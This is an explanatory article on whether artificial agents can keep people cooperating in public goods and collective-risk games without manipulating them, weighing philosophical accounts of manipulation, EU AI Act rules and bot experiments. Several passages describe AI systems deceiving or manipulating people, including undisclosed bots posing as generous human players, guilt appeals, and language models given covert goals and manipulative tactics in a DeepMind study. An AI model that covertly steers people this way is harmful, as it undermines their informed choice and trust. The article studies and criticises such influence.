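# Can artificial agents sustain human cooperation in social dilemmas without manipulating people?

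## Why does cooperation break down, and what could an artificial agent do about it?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all do better if all cooperate. Village water systems, fisheries and the climate roughly fit this description, because everyone benefits from the effort of others but gets back less from their own effort than they put in. Economists and psychologists study these situations with games played for real money. In a growing number of these experiments, they add an artificial agent, meaning any program that acts in the game or on its players, from a fixed one-line rule to a language model. Whether such an agent can keep people cooperating without manipulating them depends first on why cooperation fails in groups that contain only people.

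### Two games in numbers

The standard laboratory model is the public goods game. Players put tokens into a common pot, and the experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally, whoever paid in. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, gave each of four players 100 tokens a round and multiplied the pot by 1.5. With those values a player who contributes *g* tokens earns

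100 − *g* + 0.375 × (the sum of all four contributions).

The 0.375 is the multiplier, 1.5, divided by the four players. A player who contributes a token gets 0.375 of it back and so loses 0.625, while the group gains half a token. If everyone contributes everything, the pot of 400 becomes 600 and each player earns 150. If nobody contributes, each keeps 100. If three contribute fully and one holds back, the pot of 300 becomes 450 and each share is 112.5. The free-rider, who also kept 100 tokens, ends with 212.5, which is 62.5 more than contributing would have earned. Holding back gains the same amount when nobody else contributes, because a lone full contributor would earn 37.5 instead of 100. The dilemma exists whenever the multiplier is above one and below the number of players.

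The collective-risk dilemma replaces the multiplied pot with a target and a risk of loss. Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced it in 2008, in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*. Six players receive 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account and never gets them back. If the account holds at least 120 units at the end, the players keep whatever they have left. If the account falls short, they lose all they have left with a probability they knew from the start. A fair share is 2 units a round, or 20 in all, which leaves each player 20. Milinski and colleagues ran ten groups at each of three levels of risk.

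| Risk of losing everything if the group misses the target | Expected payoff if nobody pays | Payoff if all pay a fair share | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 36 | 20 | 0 of 10 |

This game is only loosely a social dilemma, because contributing is sometimes in a player's own interest. A player whose payment would close the gap to the target should be willing to give up to 36 of the 40 units at 90% risk, up to 20 at 50% risk, and only 4 at 10% risk. But a group can still fail through greed, since a player who expects the other five to cover the 120 units does best by paying nothing, or through mistrust, since a player who expects the others to pay nothing cannot reach the target alone. At 90% risk, half of Milinski's groups failed, although a fair split would have left each member with five times the expected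 payoff of doing nothing. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) reports a repetition at the same risk in which eight of twelve human groups succeeded. With so few groups, the difference between the two rates could be due to chance, so an artificial agent would have to raise success well above this range to show that it had an effect.

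The game stands for climate action because players pay to avoid a loss, cannot recover their payments whatever happens, and learn the outcome only at the end. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (2023) compares its threshold to targets such as 1.5 °C of warming, which the world either meets or misses. A serious difference is that the real threshold is less well known than the one in the laboratory. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found that fear of crossing a threshold made cooperation almost certain when players knew where it lay, even if they did not know how bad the consequences would be. When its location was uncertain, cooperation collapsed. Players cannot then tell whether their own payment will decide the outcome, so they again have the full incentive to hold back.

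### Why contributions fall

People usually start a public goods game by cooperating far more than self-interest predicts, but most stop by the end. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, cite a survey of twelve experiments in which average contributions began at 40 to 60 percent of the endowment, but 73 percent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing in the final round.

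The best-known explanation rests on the conditional cooperator, a person who contributes more when others contribute more. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) asked 44 Zurich students to fill in a table stating how much of 20 tokens they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three group members. A random draw made the table binding for one member of each group, so careless answers could cost money. The game ran only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation. Half the students were conditional cooperators. About 30 percent were free-riders, who entered zero in every row, and another 14 percent matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more. Most of the conditional cooperators also skewed their answers in their own favour, and only 12 percent of their entries exceeded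 what the others gave.

A simple example shows how this makes contributions fall. Suppose three people each match what the other members of their group gave on average in the previous round, and a fourth gives nothing. If the three start at 50 tokens, each sees an average of 33 and drops to it, then to 22, 15 and 10, though none of them has become more selfish. If there is no free-rider and all four members give 90 percent of the previous average, contributions still fall from 50 tokens in the first round to 19 in the tenth. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) reached the same conclusion in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, where they compared 140 participants' tables with their behaviour and stated beliefs over ten rounds. Imperfect matching was enough to drive contributions down, even in simulated groups with no free-riders.

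A rival explanation is that much early cooperation is a mistake, which players correct as they see their earnings. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation...*, distinguished between the two explanations by varying what 616 participants saw after each round. Contributions fell by 3.6 percentage points a round among those who saw only their own earnings and by 1.9 points among those who saw only their group's contributions. Before the main game, 82 percent of participants contributed to a pot they shared with computers playing at random, even though no person could benefit.

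These results weaken the claim that opening contributions measure goodwill, but they don't rule out conditional cooperation. Although the decline among people who saw only their group's contributions did not differ significantly from the decline among people who saw nothing, the estimate is imprecise enough to allow an effect of two points a round. Learning alone also doesn't easily explain an older result by James Andreoni, cited by Fischbacher and Gächter, that contributions recover when the experimenter restarts the game, though nobody has forgotten how it works. More recently, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, disputed a study that had found almost no confusion. They pointed out that in that study's data, 74 percent of people who had passed a quiz on the rules still got a key question about the incentives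 wrong. If confusion keeps contributions up, an artificial agent that explained the payoffs clearly and honestly would lower them.

Decay is also less universal than laboratory experiments suggest. In *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025) ran ten rounds with 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages, in fixed groups of five and for stakes that mattered locally. Contributions split early into a high path and a low one, and mostly stayed there. Groups in which about 60 percent of members gave more than the norm in the first few rounds were very likely to finish on the high path. Falls from the high path were more common than recoveries from the low one, so intervening in the opening rounds should achieve more than intervening later. Over longer periods, cooperation can decline even where the incentives favour it. In *Punctuated decline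 of human cooperation*, Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026) followed borrowers in Sierra Leone for five years. All members of a group would lose access to credit unless the group repaid its whole loan. The researchers traced much of the long-run decline to departures from rational behaviour that varied systematically over time, which neither strategic free-riding nor gradual learning would predict.

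### What stops the decay among people

Costly punishment has produced the most dramatic results. Fehr and Gächter let players see what each member of their group of four had given and then pay to reduce one another's earnings. A selfish player would never pay, because punishing costs money and players could not track one another from round to round. Players punished anyway, and the further someone fell below the group average, the more they reduced that person's earnings. In groups that stayed together, contributions averaged 17.0 of 20 tokens with punishment and 7.5 without, and in the last round they averaged 18.2 and 3.2. Much of the effect came from the threat of punishment, since contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible and dropped as soon as the experimenters withdrew it.

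Communication also helps, without requiring anyone to destroy earnings. In a version of the collective-risk game, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) reports better outcomes when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. The messages did not change the behavior of committed free-riders, but they led cooperative players to keep contributing for longer when the group had fallen behind. People can also protect cooperation by choosing whom they deal with, because conditional cooperators grouped with other cooperators have no free-riders to imitate. In their review of earlier work, Papamichalis and colleagues note that people who can pick their partners often sort themselves into cooperative clusters and leave non-cooperators isolated.

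### What counts as an improvement

Higher contributions don't always leave a group better off, and punishment is the clearest example. In Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups, the option to punish cut average earnings by about 40 percent in the first round but raised them by about 20 percent in the last, when the threat was credible and players seldom had to carry it out. A ten-round game can therefore make punishment look worse than a longer game would.

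Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, tested how the effect of punishment depends on the setting, varying 14 features of the game across 360 conditions with 7,100 participants. In the main set of experiments, punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 percent of the endowment but lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody does. Depending on the setting, punishment raised efficiency by as much as 43 percent or lowered it by as much as 44 percent. The best predictor of how well groups with punishment would do was whether their members could chat. How much it cost to punish someone, and how much that person lost, hardly mattered. The designer of an artificial agent that can fine people may therefore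 need to consider whether group members can chat, as well as how large the fines are.

In a threshold game, even voluntary contributions can be wasteful. Suppose six players start with 40 units each and must together contribute 120. If they contribute exactly 120, they keep 120 between them. If they contribute 150, they keep 90, and the extra 30 units bring no benefit. If they contribute 110, they have 130 left, but a 90% risk of losing it all reduces the amount they can expect to keep to 13. The average contribution is therefore less informative than whether the group reached the target, how much it had left, and who contributed. If three players give all 40 of their units and the other three give nothing, the group still reaches the target, and a success rate alone counts it the same as a group that split the contributions fairly.

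An agent can also raise cooperation without stabilising it. If it lifts contributions by ten tokens in every round, they still decline at the same rate, and cooperation will still break down in a long enough game. An agent that slows or stops the decline may add little at first but a great deal by the end. Either effect may vanish when the agent leaves, as the effect of punishment did.

An agent's contributions can raise people's earnings without making them more cooperative. In the four-player game, a bot that always gives 100 tokens adds 37.5 tokens to each human's earnings every round. If the three humans contribute nothing, each earns 137.5 tokens, compared with 100 without the bot.

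### What an artificial agent can be

The experiments give artificial agents five main roles, and each role acts on a different cause of decay.

- An example-setter plays as a member of the group and contributes by a fixed rule. It acts on what conditional cooperators see. Put a bot that always gives 100 tokens in the free-rider's place in the group of exact matchers above, and the three humans climb from 50 to 67, 78 and 85. If one of those humans is a free-rider, the other two stay at 50. The free-rider meanwhile collects the bot's money, so a good example gives that person no reason to change.
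- An adviser supplies information, a recommendation or an argument and leaves the decision to the player. It can correct gloomy beliefs about what others will do, help a group agree on fair shares of a target, or clear up confusion about the payoffs, with the risk that clarity reduces giving.
- A network recommender proposes which players should form or cut links. It tackles exploitation, the position of a cooperator stuck among people who give nothing back.
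- A sanctioner or allocator changes the payoffs themselves. It may reward contributors, fine free-riders or, in a common-pool resource game, decide how much of the shared stock each player receives. This is the only role that gives a committed free-rider a selfish reason to contribute while staying in the same group. Handing the job to a program also spares players the cost of punishing each other, though somebody must still pay for the rewards or bear the fines.
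- A delegate contributes on behalf of a person who chose or programmed it beforehand. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe delegation as a possible commitment device. The person settles on a plan before the game begins and cannot abandon it halfway, whether from temptation or from fear that the others will let the group down.

A bot suits some of these jobs because it can follow a fixed rule and keep contributing when conditional cooperators would stop to avoid being exploited. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), a review of mixed groups of people and machines, describes machine behaviour as more predictable and persistent than human behaviour, and harder for others to influence. It also reports that people cooperate less when they know they are dealing with bots, and that most of the bots that raised cooperation by giving steadily were covert.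 In one experiment it cites, however, several hidden cooperative bots failed to improve cooperation, while a single bot that openly suggested connecting cooperators with each other and excluding defectors succeeded.

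## When does influencing someone's contribution count as manipulation?

Whether experimenters manipulate players by hiding a generous bot among them depends on the definition of manipulation, which philosophers dispute. They usually place it between rational persuasion, which gives people reasons and evidence to judge for themselves, and coercion, which leaves people only one acceptable option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) sorts most definitions into three groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses or undermines reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

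In a simple case, one member of the four-player public goods game is a bot that gives all 100 tokens every round. Its designer included it so that the three humans would give more. In the undisclosed version, the humans assume that all four members are people. In the disclosed version, they read beforehand that one member is a program, that it always gives 100, and that its purpose is to encourage them.

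### Three accounts of the generous bot

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The undisclosed bot fits this account, but not neatly, because the players see the 100 tokens and may know that they are responding to them. They do not know, and could not easily discover, that somebody placed the example there to influence them. If they knew, they could discount it, as people discount advertising. On this account, the disclosed bot does not manipulate anyone, even if it raises contributions by the same amount.

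Many other versions fall between these two. For example, players might know that one member is a program but not what it is for. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that people may not know how a system makes decisions, how its makers trained it, or whether it is operating at all, and that it is unclear which of these kinds of ignorance make an influence covert.

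Robert Noggle wrote in 1996 that to manipulate someone is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for such states. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. In the undisclosed version, the players believe that a fellow participant keeps giving up money for the group when nobody is. They may also conclude that people in this group are generous, and so expect too much of the other two humans.

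A player who gives more has made a mistake if they wanted to match generous people, because they matched a machine, but not if they wanted to match whatever went into the pot. Disclosure corrects the false belief about the giver, but a conspicuous contribution of 100 could still distract players from the two human contributions, which are a better guide to how the humans will behave. Philosophers in this camp also disagree about whether the influencer's standard or an objective one counts. The undisclosed bot fails both standards, because its designer knows that the players' belief is false.

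In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015) proposed a third test, under which an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. He applied it to officials who tell people what most of their neighbours do, knowing that the message will change behaviour. He found it hard to call this manipulation if the message is true, because people can consider such information when they deliberate. By the same reasoning, the disclosed bot is a mild influence at most. The undisclosed bot does not meet the condition of truth, because it presents a designer's rule as a neighbour's choice.

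Sunstein conceded that the word "sufficiently" leaves the definition open. Some of the uncertainty about the disclosed bot is empirical, because whether it manipulates players depends partly on whether they copy a high number automatically or think about what they can infer from it.

### An open appeal to guilt

The three accounts have similar implications for the bot, but they differ on influence that is both open and emotional. Suppose a program tells a player who gave nothing that, as a result, each of the others earned 37.5 fewer tokens this round. Everyone knows it is a program, the figure is correct, and the message is meant to make the player feel guilty.

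| Account | Undisclosed generous bot | Disclosed generous bot | Open, accurate appeal to guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Faulty mental states | Manipulation, through a false belief | Usually not | Only if the guilt is undeserved or excessive |
| Insufficient reflection | Manipulation to some degree | Mild at most | Depends on whether the player can still weigh the matter |
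| Pressure short of coercion | Not on this ground | Not on this ground | Manipulation, if discomfort is what moves the player |

Guilt trips are the standard objection to the hidden-influence account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are hard to miss, yet people commonly call all of them manipulation. Defenders of the account reply that guilt the target cannot resist amounts to coercion, while a target who can resist but gives in has been persuaded by a bad reason. This reply is consistent, but it stretches the idea of coercion, since a player who gives in after the tenth message could still have contributed nothing.

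On Noggle's account, the answer depends on whether the guilt is deserved. A player who promised to contribute and then kept everything may have good reason to feel guilty, while a player who misread the instructions does not. Whether the guilt is deserved matters less on the pressure accounts, which focus on the penalty for refusing. In a 2025 book, Noggle tried to cover both pressure and trickery by defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. Pressure induces a mistake when people act against their better judgement to make it stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether all manipulative pressure works this way.

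Franklin, Tomei and Gorman's *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that it misses guilt trips and other emotional tactics. A designer therefore cannot show that an agent treats people properly just by telling them about it.

### Nudges, publicity and the freedom to opt out

A nudge is meant to shift behaviour predictably by changing how a choice is presented, without removing any option or changing the financial incentives much. In a public goods game, the designer could start the contribution slider at 100 instead of zero. Players could still move it anywhere, but those who were hurried or indifferent would probably give more.

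Defenders of nudges argue that some such influence is unavoidable. A surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and a cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level, so they may as well choose the arrangement that helps people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that the fact that some influence of a given kind is unavoidable does not justify using it on people deliberately. It gives the example of a man on a crowded subway train, who is bound to bump into other passengers but is not entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

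The argument from necessity is also weaker in games than in cafeterias. A designer can leave the contribution box empty and require each player to enter a number. Designers also don't have to add a generous bot to a group, so they cannot defend adding one as unavoidable.

In their book *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Sunstein adopted a safeguard from the philosopher John Rawls called the publicity test, under which a government should not adopt a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its citizens. The test does not require disclosure, because a researcher might willingly defend the undisclosed bot in a published article without ever having told the players. In the 2015 article, Sunstein argued that even justified manipulation should usually be open, and that openness alone is not enough. If a cinema chain announced that its previews contained subliminal advertisements,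 for example, its customers could still fairly object.

The other common defence is that people can opt out. As a New Republic review of Sunstein's work summarised it, defaults leave options open, so nobody can complain that they had no chance to act otherwise. But defaults work largely through inertia. If the designer chose a default because most people would keep it, the fact that they keep it is poor evidence that they agree with it. Sunstein replied that people do reject defaults they dislike when opting out is easy, which is a good reason to make it easy. His reply is less reassuring about people with no settled view, who may include many players in the first round of an unfamiliar game. For important decisions, the review suggested requiring an active choice, with a short explanation of the options.

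Being able to opt out doesn't correct false beliefs either. A player in the undisclosed game can give nothing in every round and still not know that the generous fourth member is a program.

### Good ends and free-riders

Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. On one view, the manipulation still counts against the interrogator's action, but the lives saved outweigh it. On another, the circumstances cancel the objection. The difference matters when a method without manipulation would also work, because on the first view the interrogator should still prefer that method.

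A free-rider also leaves others worse off. In the four-player game, someone who withholds 100 tokens reduces the other three players' combined earnings by 112.5. This might be a harm or only a failure to help, depending on what the group was entitled to expect. The case for calling it harm is stronger in a common-pool resource game, where a person who takes too much leaves less for everyone else. Sunstein held that kidnappers and others who threaten real harm have forfeited their claim to respectful treatment, at least for the purpose of stopping them. Extending this to a villager who has not paid towards a water pump would be a large step. There is usually time to explain, ask, or agree on a fine, so manipulation can rarely be defended on the grounds that nothing else would work.

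Another problem with the generous bot is that it mostly influences conditional cooperators, who are not the ones doing the harm. If one of them raises their contribution from 50 to 100 tokens and nobody follows, they lose 31.25 tokens and each of the other humans gains 18.75, including any free-rider. Anyone who excuses the deception because it stops wrongdoers would have to explain why the cooperators should bear the loss.

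A designer's good intentions do not remove every objection to manipulation. Sunstein concluded that a highly manipulative act by someone benign and well informed may be acceptable for its effects on welfare but still objectionable on grounds of autonomy and dignity. He also saw a practical reason to be suspicious of such acts, which is that someone who has good arguments and cares about the people they are influencing can normally use those arguments instead.

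### Coercion that a group agrees to

Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay *The Tragedy of the Commons* rejected appeals to conscience as a way to protect shared resources. Hardin instead recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected", such as taxes. These arrangements may be burdensome, but on most accounts they are not manipulation.

Suppose the four players vote for a fine of 70 tokens on anyone who contributes nothing. If the other three contribute everything, a player who does the same earns 150 tokens, while one who contributes nothing earns 142.5 after the fine, down from 212.5. Everyone can see the rule and calculate the payoffs. The fine changes those payoffs but leaves the players' reasoning intact, whereas manipulation, in Joseph Raz's words, "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". A fine of 70 is arguably not even coercion, because a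 player could reasonably choose to pay it. A penalty that took all of a person's earnings would be much closer to coercion.

Changing someone's situation can still be objectionable. The philosopher Joel Rudinow described a man who pretends to be suicidal in front of a police officer, so that hospital rules oblige a psychiatrist to admit him. The psychiatrist sees through the act but has to admit him anyway. The man has manipulated the officer's beliefs and used the rules to manoeuvre the psychiatrist. A change in incentives therefore needs to be made openly, and the people subject to it need some say in it.

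How much say people should have is harder to settle. Hardin required only that a majority agree. Sunstein argued that a person's own consent can justify manipulation, as when someone with a drinking problem asks a spouse to use any technique that works, but that a majority's wish to manipulate the minority is no defence. A vote for secret bots therefore differs from a vote for an open fine, because the outvoted members cannot tell which of their later decisions the bots have influenced. With an open fine, they know the rule, can see when it applies to them and can campaign against it.

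### How AI researchers define manipulation

A program may have no intentions in the ordinary sense, which creates a problem for accounts that require a manipulator who means to manipulate. Carroll and colleagues set out four features on which a definition might draw:

- Incentives: the system has an incentive to change people if doing so would increase its reward during training. A bot that always gives 100 tokens has none. A bot trained to maximise the group's contributions does, because changing what players believe or do is a way to get more reward.
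- Intent: the system's behaviour fits a process of reasoning or planning about how an action serves an objective. One proposed test is that the system took an action when others were available, and that no alternative had a higher expected value given its model of the world. The authors state that this implies nothing about a machine mind and does not excuse the designers.
- Covertness: the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
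- Harm: on one definition, the person would have been better off overall if the system had not acted. Applying it requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and a judgement about which changes are bad.

They think manipulation probably has to be covert, because someone who is aware of an influence is persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. Applied to the guilt message, this view has the same weakness as the hidden-influence account, because it would classify an appeal that someone resents but can resist as coercion.

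A fixed-rule bot scores low on incentives and intent, but its designer may have searched for an effective influence by trying ten rules and keeping the one that raised contributions most. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing intention to a system based on its designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's aims, or foreseeable effects. Michael Klenk's account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doesn't require intent. It counts influence as manipulation when the influencer is careless about whether the method reveals any reason for people to do what the influencer wants. A designer who selects a bot only for its effect on contributions could fall under that definition.

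*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. The paper calls this a harm of process, which occurs even if the attempt fails, and distinguishes it from a harm of outcome, which occurs only if the person changes their mind or behaviour to their own detriment.

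The Google DeepMind researchers tested the distinction in nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with a language model that had a covert goal, or read a one-sided set of information cards. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the goal without those tactics and told it not to deceive. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. We therefore cannot tell whether an agent used manipulative tactics on players from whether their contributions rose.

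Other recent definitions do not settle whether manipulation must be covert. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts rational persuasion with influence that occurs without the target's full awareness or understanding. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in language models, emphasizes the exploitation of vulnerabilities and treats covertness as common but not universal.

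### What European law prohibits

The ban on manipulation in the European Union's AI Act is much narrower than any of these definitions. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, only if the techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

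The harm threshold excludes many cases. If the undisclosed bot induces a player to give 50 extra tokens, the player loses at most 31.25 of them, which are typically worth very little money. Akbulut and colleagues chose a lower threshold for their tests, partly because researchers cannot ethically cause significant harm and partly because small harms to individuals can add up to a large one across a society. *Manipulation and the AI Act* argues that small harms can also add up for one person, who may lose only an evening at a time to a manipulative platform but years in total.

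The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025. According to the law firm Reed Smith, formal enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026) reports that the duties in Article 50 began to apply the same day. One requires providers to ensure that people interacting directly with an AI system know it is one, unless this is obvious. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that these duties apply whatever the system's risk category. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed only parts of Article 50. For instance, systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the content they generate.

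The duty to inform requires less than the disclosure in the generous-bot example. A provider can comply by stating that a system is artificial, without explaining what the system is meant to get people to do. The Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and its recitals exclude programs that only carry out rules written by people. A laboratory bot that always gives 100 tokens is therefore probably outside the Act for both reasons, but the Act would cover a trained adviser that a water authority offered to farmers.

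### Four criteria and the evidence for each

Neither philosophers nor lawyers offer a definition that settles every case, so it is more useful to ask separate questions about an influence. The philosopher Anne Barnhill has similarly recommended that applied ethicists identify the feature that prompts the charge of manipulation and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. The accounts above suggest four criteria for respecting people's autonomy: people know about the influence, they can refuse it, it works through relevant reasons or open incentives, and those it affects have authorised it.

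Disclosure addresses the concern about hidden influence. Before participants decide, researchers tell them that an agent is artificial, what it is doing and why. Evidence of disclosure includes the wording of the instructions and whether participants understood them. Carroll and colleagues caution that asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to agree that it did. It would be better to ask players to predict the agent's next move and explain its purpose. Researchers can also compare groups that know about the agent with groups that do not, to find out whether its effect depends on ignorance. Reactions at the debriefing matter too, because Sunstein regards a justified sense of betrayal afterwards as a common mark of manipulation.

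The second criterion, refusal, comes from debates about opting out and coercion. The relevant evidence includes what people must do to refuse the agent, what they lose by refusing, and how many refuse. A low rate of refusal could reflect either approval or inertia. An experiment can separate the two by requiring an active choice or by varying the effort that refusal takes. If acceptance falls sharply once people have to choose, the earlier acceptance was mostly inertia. Members of a group with a binding rule cannot refuse it case by case, so they must be free to refuse earlier, when they vote on the rule or decide whether to join.

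Noggle's and Sunstein's accounts support the third criterion, that an agent should work through relevant reasons or open incentives. For an agent that sends messages, researchers can record how often it exaggerates, misleads or plays on unwarranted emotion, separately from how well it succeeds. For one that sets an example, they can compare what players believe about the other members with the truth. If contributions drop as soon as players learn a fact that the designer withheld, those contributions depended largely on a false impression. For fines and rewards, the test is whether players can correctly state what each choice would earn them. Researchers can also check whether the effect lasts when people have time to think.

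The fourth criterion, authorisation, draws on Hardin's agreed coercion and Sunstein's distinction between individual and majority consent. A vote to adopt the agent is the clearest evidence of authorisation, especially if the voters have already played both with and without it. Reports of the vote should include the size of the minority and how its members fared afterwards. A signed consent form for an experiment is weaker evidence, because it authorises the study in general and may not mention the agent. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they would want a system to influence them, and asking again afterwards whether they approve of the change. The answers given in advance deserve more weight, because people who have been effectively manipulated might also approve afterwards.

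## Do artificial players who set a good example raise contributions?

If people cooperate conditionally, a generous bot should raise their contributions. Suppose a group has three humans and one bot, and the bot gives 100 tokens instead of 0. For each human, the average contribution of the other three players rises by 33 tokens, so someone who matches half of any change in that average should give about 17 more. The other two humans also give more, which raises the average again. If all three keep matching half, each ends up giving 25 tokens more than they would with a bot that gives nothing.

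### A test in groups of four

Mutzner and colleagues ran an experiment with 236 people that can test this prediction. Each group had three humans and one bot and stayed together for ten rounds. The bot gave 100 tokens every round, gave nothing, or matched the group's average from the round before. Some groups read that the fourth member was human, and the others that it was an AI. Nobody learned the bot's strategy. After each round, players saw the group's total and their own earnings, but not what each member had given.

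The bot's strategy made little or no difference. In every condition, average contributions started at roughly 40 to 50 tokens and fell to around 30 to 40. Groups with the generous bot tended to contribute the most, those with the free-riding bot somewhat less, and those with the matching bot the least, but the trajectories largely overlapped. No gap of 17 or 25 tokens appeared.

Players responded to one another, but much more weakly than the prediction assumes. They contributed 0.14 tokens more for each extra token the others had contributed on average in the previous round, and 0.28 more for each extra token they themselves had contributed in that round. At these rates, replacing a free-riding bot with a generous one should raise each human's contribution by about 5 tokens at first and about 7 in the long run.

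The experiment was too small to detect an effect of 7 tokens reliably. The 236 participants belonged to about 80 groups, and people in the same group influence each other, so their contributions are not 236 independent observations. Participants' average contributions had a standard deviation of about 21 tokens. With about 26 groups per strategy and a modest correlation within groups, a comparison of two strategies has a margin of error of roughly 8 tokens. The results therefore count against the simple prediction but do not rule out a small effect.

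The paper's regression also found no significant effect of strategy, but this adds little to the raw averages, which are better evidence. The regression holds constant what the other members gave in the previous round, which appears to include the bot's own contribution. If the bot's strategy influenced people only by raising that amount, the regression would show no effect, however much contributions rose.

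The label made no detectable difference either. Contributions were an estimated 0.4 tokens lower with the AI label, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.75 lower to 2.95 higher. Mutzner and colleagues concluded that any effect was smaller than 5 tokens, using a test they had not preregistered. Their analysis accounted for repeated decisions by the same person but not for correlation between people in the same group. By a rough calculation, their conclusion would still hold unless that correlation exceeded about 0.4, which seems unlikely given how weakly these players responded to each other. It is less clear whether the result applies to bots that do influence people, because nobody was following this bot's example and the label therefore had little influence to weaken.

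The response may have been weak because players saw only totals, which the authors argue diluted the bot's behaviour and made it impossible to attribute. Dilution cannot be the whole explanation, because the prediction of 17 tokens already divides the bot's contribution by three, and players could work out what the others had given by subtracting their own contribution from the total. But they could not see that one member was giving everything. If the other two humans give 40 tokens each, the average for a player's three groupmates is 60 with a generous bot and 27 with a free-riding one. Three ordinary people could produce either figure, so no individual stands out as someone to imitate or resent. The stakes were also low, since a full endowment was worth less than 7 pence at 1,500 tokens to the pound.

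### When people can see who gave

Artificial players that always cooperated did raise contributions in an older experiment where people could see individual choices. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, placed 24 online players in a network where each had five neighbours. In each of ten rounds, players received 10 points and saw what every neighbour had given. In 30 of the games, a computer secretly played four of the positions and gave either 10 points every round or nothing. The researchers spread these positions out so that nearly every human had exactly one as a neighbour.

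People gave more when the planted players gave everything and less when they gave nothing. For each point that the planted cooperators gave above the normal level, the 20 humans together gave between 0.80 and 1.38 points more, depending on the shape of the network. In the simplest network, four separate groups of six, the increase was 1.04 points. This is consistent with each person matching a little over half of any change in their neighbours' average, which is close to the assumption behind the prediction of 17 tokens.

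The contrast with Mutzner and colleagues' estimate of 0.14 suggests that visibility matters but doesn't prove it, because the two experiments also differed in group size, the return on each contribution and their participants. The earlier experiment used a panel of experienced players. A proper test would be to run the same game with and without individual feedback.

Suri and Watts also found two limits on the effect. In another 20 games, they placed the four planted cooperators in adjacent pairs, so that some people had two as neighbours and others had none. People with two gave more than people with none but less than people with one. They concluded that too much generosity leads people to free-ride. Cooperation also did not spread beyond direct neighbours. People two steps away from a planted cooperator gave slightly less than people in the same positions in all-human games. An earlier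 analysis by Fowler and Christakis had reported that cooperation spreads up to three steps, but its groups changed every round, so the two results are hard to compare. If the effect reaches only direct neighbours, a designer who wants to influence many people needs many bots, placed well apart.

In experiments on leading by example among people, one randomly chosen group member contributes first, and the others see the amount before they decide. *Leading-by-example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2023) pooled the original data from 14 such studies. In the 11 that also had groups without a leader, having a leader raised contributions by about 11 percentage points of the endowment. Followers gave about 0.7 tokens more for each extra token from the leader. Part of this correlation may arise because leaders are likely to give more after seeing their followers give generously.

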